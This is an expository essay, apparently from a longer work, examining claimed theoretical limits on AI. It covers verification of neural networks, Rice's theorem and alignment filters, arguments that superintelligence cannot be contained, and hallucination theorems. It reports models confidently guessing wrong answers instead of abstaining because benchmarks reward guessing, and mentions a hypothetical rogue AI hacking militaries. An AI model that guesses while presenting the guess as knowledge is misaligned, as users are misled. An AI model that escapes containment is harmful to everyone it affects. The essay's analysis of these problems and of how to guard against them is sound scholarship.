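A single run of a fixed network, called a forward pass, always halts because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If the input has L bits, one can check any computable property of the output by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe this as decidable but intractable. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values.

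Networks of ReLU units allow a better method. For any fixed choice of which units pass their totals on and which output 0, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and computers can check many properties of such sums quickly. But with 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good software skips most of them, though no known method is fast in every case.

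In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard. A network with one hidden layer shows why. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The condition "x or y or not z" becomes the unit ReLU(z − x − y), which outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For each input x, the network also adds x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. With many such conditions, the network's total is 0 if and only if every input is 0 or 1 and all the conditions hold.

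So proving that the total is always above 0 means proving that no choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

The result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Later tools have handled networks with millions of weights, usually for narrow properties, such as whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. LLMs can have hundreds of billions of weights, and the properties people want from them are much broader. Exhaustive proofs about a large model's behaviour are therefore a long way off, but the obstacle is the amount of computation they require. Better methods, or networks trained to be easy to check, could reduce that amount, whereas no advance could produce the checker that Rice's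 theorem rules out.

### Building the guarantee in

Melo and colleagues start from Rice's theorem and reach a constructive conclusion. They represent the desired behaviour by a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Unless the judge is trivial and accepts everything, no program can decide, for every AI system, whether all its outputs would satisfy that judge. They stress that this limit concerns arbitrary systems. Developers can instead start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, so that every system they build this way has those properties too.

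For example, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat may output 1.3. A final step that replaces numbers above 1 with 1, and numbers below 0 with 0, guarantees a valid probability for every image, whatever the weights are.

The general version of this is a filter that runs the model, then runs the judge on the output. If the judge rejects the output, the filter gives a standard reply that the judge accepts. This works without analysing the model's weights, but the model and the judge must always halt, and every input must have an acceptable reply. The guarantee doesn't make the system useful, since a system that always gives the standard reply also satisfies the judge.

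Loops can break the guarantee. An LLM writes tokens until it produces a marker that ends the text. In principle it might never produce one, so the software stops it after a fixed number of tokens. An AI agent, which runs the model repeatedly to carry out a task, may have no such limit, so its final output might never reach the judge. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning prolong the loop by adding "Wait" when the model is about to finish.

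Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that subtracts a growing time penalty, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any further gain. The penalty is the weaker safeguard because it works only if the system maximises this reward, while the counter works regardless of the system's goal.

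Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, so the suggestion that it is goes too far. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program P for *n* steps, and outputs "attack" if P has halted and "fine" otherwise. This program always halts, but it avoids "attack" for every *n* only if P runs forever, so checking whether it ever outputs "attack" is as hard as the halting problem. The input's length must also be limited, as it is in the example of a fixed network.

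Even with both limits, trying every case is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping systems to something like 2⁸⁰ cases rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At a billion checks a second, one computer would take about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ cases. The filter is more promising because it checks only the outputs the model produces.

### Arbitrary programs in an open world

Defenders of the impossibility claim can reply that a very capable AI will not stay within such a design. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used computability theory to argue that guaranteed containment of a superintelligence is impossible. According to CSER, their argument assumes that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its work, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable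 Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes their use of Rice's theorem.

CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that solving real problems doesn't require it to. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet hardly anyone calls people unpredictable in principle. The assumption that an AI will run arbitrary programs is more realistic now than in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code. Developers can still restrict which code an agent runs, but this may make it less capable, and no theorem determines by how much.

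Some properties of a system can be proved even when it runs arbitrary programs. The seL4 kernel has to run whatever software its users install, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what that software will compute. Later proofs nevertheless showed that, if the kernel is set up correctly, no program can alter memory it has no permission to change. The proofs are about what the kernel allows, so they don't depend on what the program tries to do. Similarly, some questions about a powerful AI model may have provable answers even if others are undecidable. This is also a problem for *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable.

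A real computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a program that receives no outside input must stop or return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for such a program. Gumbau Mezquita replies that Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem on finite structures rules out verification across all finite hardware configurations. But an operator only needs to verify a particular computer. Melo and colleagues make the more practical objection that checking a computer this way requires a much larger one, which would itself need checking.

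Verification is also harder when a system operates in an open environment. A proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker chooses, but whether an output causes harm also depends on the world outside the program. Any proof about harm therefore needs a model of that world, and its conclusion may not hold if the model is wrong.

Engineers sometimes respond that society already relies on software without guarantees, such as the programs that run banks and cars. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* answers that an AI failure could be far more widespread, for example if a rogue system hacked both the US and Chinese militaries. This is a good reason to demand stronger guarantees for AI than for banking software, but it isn't evidence that they are impossible.

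### Saying what "safe" means

Rice's theorem applies only to properties with a precise definition, and "safe" has none that everyone accepts. Anyone trying to prove a system safe has the same problem. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the judge, and they admit that writing it is the main difficulty in practice.

A company might want guarantees about an AI assistant that sends emails. The rule "Never write to an address outside the approved list" is precise, and a few lines of code can enforce it. "Never mislead the recipient" is harder to enforce because it depends on what is true, what the recipient already believes and which omissions matter, and nobody knows how to write a program that checks all this correctly. The company could train a classifier on examples of misleading emails and block any email it flags. This would guarantee that every email sent had passed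 the classifier, but misleading emails that the classifier failed to recognise would still be sent.

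## Learning theory and the claim that hallucination is inevitable

In January 2024 three researchers in Singapore announced a proof that no training method can ever stop language models from making things up, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* brought it to a wide audience. The proof is correct, but they define "hallucination" far more broadly than most people do. Other theorems concern false statements in the ordinary sense, which a model can avoid by replying that it doesn't know.

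### What counts as a hallucination

Truth is hard to define formally, so Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, replace it with a computable function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every input text s. The model is trained on examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs. It hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has been trained on, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s.

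By this definition the output need not be plausible, or even make a claim. Many pocket calculators can display only numbers below 10¹⁰⁰. Such a calculator can handle 69! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 69), which is about 1.71 × 10⁹⁸. But 70! is about 1.20 × 10¹⁰⁰, so the calculator displays "Error". Since "Error" is not the value of 70!, the calculator hallucinates with respect to the factorial function. (Strictly speaking, its rounded value for 69! is a hallucination too.)

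Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings. Under their definition, a model that explains why it can't write them all out is hallucinating, and so is a person who gives the same explanation. "I don't know" is also a hallucination unless f gives it as the correct output.

### A function built to disagree

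The first theorem covers any list of models that a program can generate, including every stage of each model's training:

*For every such list, there is a computable function f with respect to which every model on the list hallucinates.*

The proof is a diagonalisation that defines the "correct" output for input *i* to differ from model *i*'s output. A second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors if the correct output for input *i* differs from the outputs of models 1 to *i*. Model 1 is then wrong on every input, model 2 on every input from the second onwards, and so on.

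Suppose input 3 is "What is the capital of France?" and models 1 to 3 all reply "Paris". Under the construction, the correct output must then be some other text, such as "Parit", the next five-letter string in alphabetical order, so all three models count as hallucinating.

A third theorem states that for each computable model there is a computable function f that the model gets wrong, and f may differ from model to model. Xu and colleagues told Scientific American that for any LLM "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Their paper supports this with the premise that the formal world of f is part of the real world. In one sense it is, because someone could define f and ask a model to compute it. A simple request of this kind is "Write a reply that differs from the reply you will write", which no model or person can fulfil. But f need not give true answers, and could, for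 example, give "Parit" as the capital of France.

Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained only on input-output pairs and used as general problem solvers. They call the third theorem "inapplicable" to models that receive other information about f, for example from a search engine, a database or a calculator. They are wrong to include the calculator, because a model with a fixed calculator attached is still a computable system, and diagonalisation produces a function that it gets wrong too. A tool helps only if its contents depend on f, as in a database of correct answers. Still, by Xu and colleagues' own account, the theorem does not cover a chatbot that looks up facts.

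They also consider models that sometimes decline to answer. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but one that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true even if the answer is right, as the example of Paris shows.

The abstract of the first version, as quoted on the web specialist Hidde de Vries's blog, stated that LLMs "will therefore always hallucinate". Communications of the ACM repeated the claim without qualification. The 2025 version adds the condition "if used as general problem solvers".

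### Five limits at once

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* derives one limit, hallucination, partly from the diagonal argument. It also claims four others: poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents and a poor match between text and images. Those four depend largely on how developers build and train current models. For instance, models use long texts badly partly because training rarely covers the most distant positions. Such limits may be serious, but they don't apply to every possible program.

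The paper makes a mistake in arguing that every model errs infinitely often. It constructs a function that, on input *k*, contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the function contradicts each model only once. The conclusion still holds because Xu and colleagues' second theorem proves it correctly.

According to another theorem in the paper, the number of examples needed to learn *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a perfect score would require infinitely many. But a model can memorise the facts. If there are 1,000 of them, all equally likely to come up, about 11,500 correct examples have a 99% chance of including every fact, and a model that stores them all makes no errors.

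The paper's theorem on the halting problem is correct. Any model that answers "halts" or "runs forever" for every program is wrong about infinitely many programs, because otherwise a finite table of corrections would turn it into a solution of the halting problem. But the theorem does not allow "don't know" as a third answer.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suppose users enter input 1 with probability 1/2, input 2 with probability 1/4, input 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many inputs come after the twentieth, but their total probability is less than one in a million. A model that is right on the first twenty inputs and wrong on all the others will therefore almost never give a wrong answer.

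Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this fact to reply to Xu and colleagues. They let each input have several acceptable outputs. For a question about the continuum hypothesis, one of these could be that the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove it. They prove a slightly stronger version of the negative result, in which a single choice of acceptable outputs makes every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, whatever the acceptable outputs are, enough training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. The training examples must be correct and come from the same source as the inputs users enter later.

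Their proof uses a program they call a rote memoriser, which stores all its training examples and returns an empty text for any other input. This is enough because very long inputs are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough data set will include nearly everything users enter.

The training set may have to be extremely large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend rote memorisation, but they show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language. They argue that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in diagonalisation.

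That answers the diagonal argument well, but it gives no reason to expect few errors from the amount of data a company can collect. A low probability of error is also little reassurance if an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

Xu and colleagues describe their third theorem as similar to one that Mark Gold published in 1967. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) presents Gold's problem as a game. A language here is any set of texts or of numbers. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its members one at a time, so that every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the language without being told whether it is right. The learner identifies the language if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

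Gold proved that for some lists no learner can always succeed. A simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example shows why. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each whole number *n*, the set of integers from −*n* upwards. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, since it may be the right answer. The opponent then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer is eventually revealed, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

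Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming the language to producing a member of it that the opponent has not yet revealed. In the example this is easy, because any number larger than all those revealed so far belongs to the language, whichever one it is. They prove that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite.

Their algorithm keeps the candidates that contain everything revealed so far. Among these, it looks for candidates that lie inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. It considers more of the list at each step and generates from the last candidate that passes this test. From some point on, the true language passes. Any candidate further down the list that also passes must lie inside the true language, so its members are valid outputs.

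To stay safe, the algorithm may use an ever smaller part of the language. For example, a learner that always picks a larger number will never produce −5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable, and both *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) address this question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

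The positive theorem shows that Gold's limit depends on requiring the learner to identify the language, and no longer holds when the learner only has to generate sentences in it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will be truthful, because membership of a language may mean only that a sentence is grammatical, and the learner can never determine when its errors have stopped.

### One birthday in five

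In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive an estimate of how often a model will be wrong about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no general rule can predict. Diagonalisation gives no such estimate. Their result applies to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict a large collection of text.

The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

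Suppose that the data contain a billion birthday statements, all correct and in the same format, and that 200 million of them (20%) concern people whose birthday appears only once in the data. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest do not include that person's birthday. So when a new birthday question comes from the same source, there is also about a 20% chance that the model has never seen the answer. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. For those people, a calibrated model can only spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. It is right once in 365 times, so it gives a wrong date for about 19.9% of all questions.

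Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In this example, their version guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that the error rate is no lower than

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion statements, this comes to about 18.9% minus δ.

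A model can avoid these errors if the last term, δ, is large enough. Suppose a model gives the right date for everyone in its data and replies "I don't know" for everyone else. It makes no errors, and its δ is 20%, because it is confident of all its replies but only 80% of the replies in the source text match them. The guaranteed error rate then falls to zero. Base models don't usually behave like this, because their training rewards them for matching the source text, which contains dates and few admissions of ignorance. Later training can change this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after further training.

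Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, or about facts that occur many times in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. Models do make such mistakes, but for other reasons. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and found one.

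These theorems also simplify what a fact is. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework does not define truth separately from the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

### Tests that reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only the questions it can handle with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the same system hallucinates on almost every input, because they count "I don't know" as an error. The two papers do not contradict each other, since they define hallucination differently.

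If models can abstain, their frequent guessing needs an explanation. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

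"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper gives two, but its formula yields three.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is 70% sure, its expected score is −0.2, so abstaining is better.

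The arithmetic shows that current scoring favours guessing. It does not prove that scoring is the main reason models still hallucinate. That depends on how far developers train their models to do well on such tests. But if Kalai and colleagues are right, developers can reduce hallucination by changing the tests.

A week after the paper appeared, the business school IMD published *LLMs will hallucinate forever* (Parra Moyano, 2025), which drew the opposite lesson. Parra Moyano writes that the paper confirms that hallucination is a fundamental feature of language models, and calls it "a Gödelian inevitability". He compares a model's training data to a company rulebook that cannot be both complete and free of contradictions. But Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent formal systems, and he describes the training data as inconsistent. He also claims that an AI lacks the human capacity to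 say "I do not know", then reports that OpenAI's models went from abstaining about 1% of the time to over 50% with GPT-5. His advice to have people check what AI systems produce is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

### More confidence than the parts supply

The theorems that Michal Karpowicz of Samsung proves in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* do not rely on Gödel. They concern how a model combines knowledge held by its different parts. When a question makes the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports can have all of these properties:

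- it reports what the parts know truthfully
- it adds no confidence beyond what they supply
- it keeps every relevant part involved
- it gives the best answer that their knowledge supports

Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about two countries negotiating a trade agreement but not about how the talks ended. It could make up an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%. It could respond that it has no information, which leaves out the talks. Or it could describe the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this last response as a sacrifice too, because users may find it unsatisfying, but most people who complain about hallucination would be happy with it.

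Extra confidence can arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose two parts of a transformer each favour answer A over answer B by 80% to 20%, or odds of 4 to 1. The transformer adds their scores, which multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. That figure is correct if the two parts have independent evidence and A and B were equally likely beforehand, but too high if both parts rely on the same evidence. The theorem measures the gap between the parts and the whole, and its size depends on how one divides the model into parts. Karpowicz states that this does not show that the answer is false, or that every model or every question must lead to failure.

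### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they don't know. Its test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, has about 6,000 questions. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring for a confidence target of 50%. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

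The table shows the percentages of wrong answers and abstentions for three models from 2026. They are calculated from scores that Artificial Analysis published in March for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in its spring results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in its autumn results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
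| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave far more wrong answers, because it seldom abstained. A theorem that applies equally to both models cannot explain a difference this large. The difference fits the view that abstaining depends on training.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in the autumn results, 54. No model answered more than 68% of the questions correctly, so Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 14%. That is lower than the rates for the models in the table, but still substantial. The questions are difficult, so error rates in everyday use may be quite different.

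A model can easily keep its hallucination rate low by abstaining. In slightly earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, because it declined to answer nearly every question it could not get right.

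## Running time and the claim that AI agents must fail

Some attempts to prove that language models must hallucinate use diagonalisation. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) instead starts from running time. It argues that an LLM does too little computation for each token it writes to carry out many everyday tasks, so the model and any AI agent that relies on it must get them wrong. The proof fails, although related theorems do limit what a model can compute before it starts writing.

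### Six pages and a "mathematical wall"

Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin posted their six-page paper online on 10 July 2025 and revised it twice within five days. It attracted little attention until WIRED wrote about it in January 2026. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and repeated what Vishal Sikka had told WIRED about AI agents: "There is no way they can be reliable." *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds* recommended the study to readers unconvinced by earlier criticism of LLMs.

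CipherWatch's *The Hallucination Problem in Your AI Security Tools Is Not Getting Fixed* tells security professionals that the limits "are proven" and that no training can remove them. It also credits Sikka and Sikka's paper with showing that errors multiply when agents pass work to one another, but the paper does not claim this. The idea is reasonable if nobody corrects the errors. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps completes them all without an error only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes with no uncorrected errors 90% of the time.

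CipherWatch then recommends LLMs for "verification-class problems", such as checking whether an alert matches a known attack, and attributes this distinction to the paper. Sikka and Sikka argue nearly the opposite, that LLMs cannot reliably verify the results of complex tasks.

### The theorem

A transformer's attention layers compare every token in a text with every other. For N tokens this takes about N² comparisons, and each costs about *d* operations, where *d* is the number of values the network uses to represent a token. Sikka and Sikka therefore estimate the work behind one new token at N²*d* operations, whatever the text asks for. Their theorem then runs:

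*If a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N, then an LLM or an LLM-based agent will unavoidably hallucinate in its response.*

O(n³) means the number of steps is at most some constant times n³ once n is large. Taken literally, a task "of complexity O(n³)" could be very easy, but Sikka and Sikka evidently mean tasks that need at least that many steps.

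This is the theorem in the last version of the paper, dated 15 July. Web Directions quotes it with N³ instead of n³, and adds the condition that *d* is less than N. That wording at least compares suitable quantities, since N³ exceeds N²*d* exactly when N exceeds *d*. But it covers only prompts longer than *d*, which is often several thousand tokens. The 15 July wording has no such restriction, so short prompts are enough to test it.

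Sikka and Sikka use "hallucinate" in yet another sense, which includes a correct answer that the model reached by accident without carrying out the task properly. They don't consider that a model could reply "I can't do that", which need not be false. So even a model that lacks the time for a task does not have to hallucinate in the ordinary sense.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The proof cites a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

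*If t₂ grows sufficiently faster than t₁, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time O(t₂) but not in time O(t₁).*

For powers of *n*, any larger power grows fast enough, so some problems are solvable in time O(n³) but not in time O(n²).

The proof uses diagonalisation with a time limit. A program D receives the text of a program P, followed by any amount of meaningless padding. If the whole input has *n* symbols, D runs P on that input for *n*^2.5 steps. If P answers within this limit, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers "no". Running P adds some overhead, but D still finishes within about *n*³ steps.

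Suppose that some program P gave the same answers as D in at most *c*·n² steps, for some constant *c*. However large *c* is, enough padding on the input makes n^2.5 larger than *c*·n². D then has enough steps to run P and give the opposite answer, so no such P exists.

The theorem shows that some problem needs more than n² steps, but that problem is D's, which is about predicting programs. The theorem doesn't show that matrix multiplication, the paper's main cubic example, needs n³ steps, and faster methods exist. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 steps, and later methods take fewer than n^2.4.

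The theorem is also asymptotic, so showing that a model fails on a particular prompt would require comparing actual numbers of steps.

### Comparing the numbers

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with *d* = 4,096, the theorem requires *n* to be below 1,000, so n³ is less than a billion. Sikka and Sikka allow N²*d* operations for a single token, which is about 4.1 billion, so the supposedly impossible task needs less than a quarter of them.

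Shorter prompts make the mismatch worse. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model from Meta performs 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. With *n* at most 16, n³ is at most 4,096. N²*d* is also a poor estimate for short texts, since it comes to only about 900,000 here. Most of the operations come from multiplying by the model's weights. Two operations per weight per token, with 3.2 billion weights and 17 tokens, gives almost exactly the measured figure.

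Matrix multiplication stays within the supposed limit at every size, provided the prompt lists the numbers to be multiplied. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N²*d* is at least 1.6 trillion, while the schoolbook method needs a million multiplications. Two *n*-by-*n* matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, and the square of that, 4n⁴, is always more than n³. Sikka and Sikka say that the model will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed its vocabulary size, but vocabulary size is the number of different tokens the model can use and does not affect how long the multiplication takes.

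Another example in the paper is listing every string of *k* tokens over a set of *n* tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so the list can be enormous. The paper adds that a model cannot correctly say how many strings there are either, but the formula gives the number without anyone writing them out. For ten tokens and strings of length 20, it is 10²⁰.

This arithmetic does not show that an LLM *will* multiply matrices correctly, since training may not find suitable weights. But in that case, its mistakes are due to the weights rather than a shortage of operations.

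### One token and a whole answer

Even if a task does need more than N²*d* operations, that figure is the work for one token, and a model usually writes many. By the same estimate, an answer of 10,000 tokens to the 1,000-token prompt involves more than 40 trillion operations. (Actual software does less because it stores and reuses earlier results.)

In a forum thread about *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the paper's argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The processor sorts the list over many cycles. Similarly, people who cannot do a long multiplication instantly can often still do it in several steps with pencil and paper.

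Sikka and Sikka also offer a more direct argument that avoids the hierarchy theorem. They point out that someone could write a prompt whose task takes more operations than the model performs for a prompt of that length. This is easy to do. For example, a user could ask the model to square a number a trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a certain 600-digit number. Nobody knows a general shortcut for this if the factors of the 600-digit number are secret, so a model that had to answer at once would almost certainly fail. The argument is fair for that case, but it gives no reason to expect failure on a task that the model can work through in the text it is allowed to write.

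### What a transformer can do in one pass

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied the same question with a more suitable measure than total running time. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), they proved that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has at most a constant times log N bits, a limit that grows very slowly with the input length N.

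TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits made of logic gates and threshold units like those of a perceptron. The number of gates and units may grow as a power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay the same. For the result about transformers, a single simple program must also be able to construct the circuit for every input length. Parity is in TC⁰, and so are yes-or-no versions of sorting and of multiplying long numbers.

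A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions at once within each layer. It can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Matrix multiplication suits it well in principle, because each entry of the result can be computed separately. When the entries are whole numbers, computing each binary digit of the result is a problem in TC⁰, even though the schoolbook method takes n³ steps.

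Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and rearranges the cups N times. A simple program can track the ball in about N steps, far fewer than N². Yet most researchers believe that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve this problem for every N, because each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before. (With four cups, such a circuit can combine the rearrangements in parallel, so the problem is in TC⁰.) Running time alone is therefore a bad guide to what a transformer can do in one pass, since it may be unable to do a fast task but able to do a slower one.

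Researchers often describe tasks like the five-cup problem as provably impossible for transformers that answer immediately. But the proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as inputs grow. Nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

The hierarchy theorem does give one unconditional result. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, a single pass takes only slightly more than N² steps, so there is some problem solvable in N³ steps that no transformer can solve in one pass. This doesn't settle whether TC⁰ equals P, because TC⁰ also includes circuits far larger than any transformer, such as those with N¹⁰⁰ parts. The result is the part of Sikka and Sikka's argument that remains valid, but it concerns an idealised network that accepts inputs of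 any length, and it doesn't identify an ordinary task on which the network fails.

### What changes with a chain of thought

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers that write intermediate tokens before answering. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of the input's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The result assumes a slight change to how a standard transformer rescales its internal signals.

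The proof that transformers can solve every problem in P uses a transformer to imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next step depends on the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. The transformer finds that position by adding up all the moves so far, then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there. Conversely, any problem a transformer can solve with polynomially many tokens is in P, because an ordinary program can run the transformer in a polynomial number of steps per token.

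A shorter chain of thought adds less, and the gain is slight if the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. When the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input's length, the network can follow the ball under any fixed number of cups by writing down the arrangement after each move.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that transformers have hard mathematical bounds on certain multi-step problems, and that attempts to get past these bounds increasingly look like short-term fixes. In principle, a chain of thought is more than a short-term fix, because with suitable weights it removes the bound for every problem in P. This does not show that training will find those weights or that the tokens will be affordable.

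### "Turing-complete"

Some writers go to the other extreme and cite proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The proof that Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published in 2019 assumes that the transformer can write as many intermediate results as it needs and that the numbers inside it can have unlimited precision.

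A deployed model has neither advantage. It stores numbers in a fixed number of bits and can process at most a fixed number of tokens, called its context window. If the window holds a million tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. That number is huge but finite, so a model that always writes the most likely token must eventually stop or start repeating itself. The forum commenter hwayne goes slightly too far in saying that enough predictions can eventually solve any decidable problem, because some decidable problems need more memory than the window holds.

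A laptop has finite memory too, and people still call it Turing-complete because they can keep adding storage. An LLM's memory can be extended in the same way. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing Google model, with no change to its weights, could run a universal Turing machine when connected to an external memory. The model only had to respond correctly to a limited set of prompts, while ordinary software read and wrote the memory.

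Turing-completeness, like universal approximation, concerns what some program or set of weights could do. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, is also Turing-complete, but that doesn't imply that it will soon perform practical tasks such as booking flights.

### Checking a route

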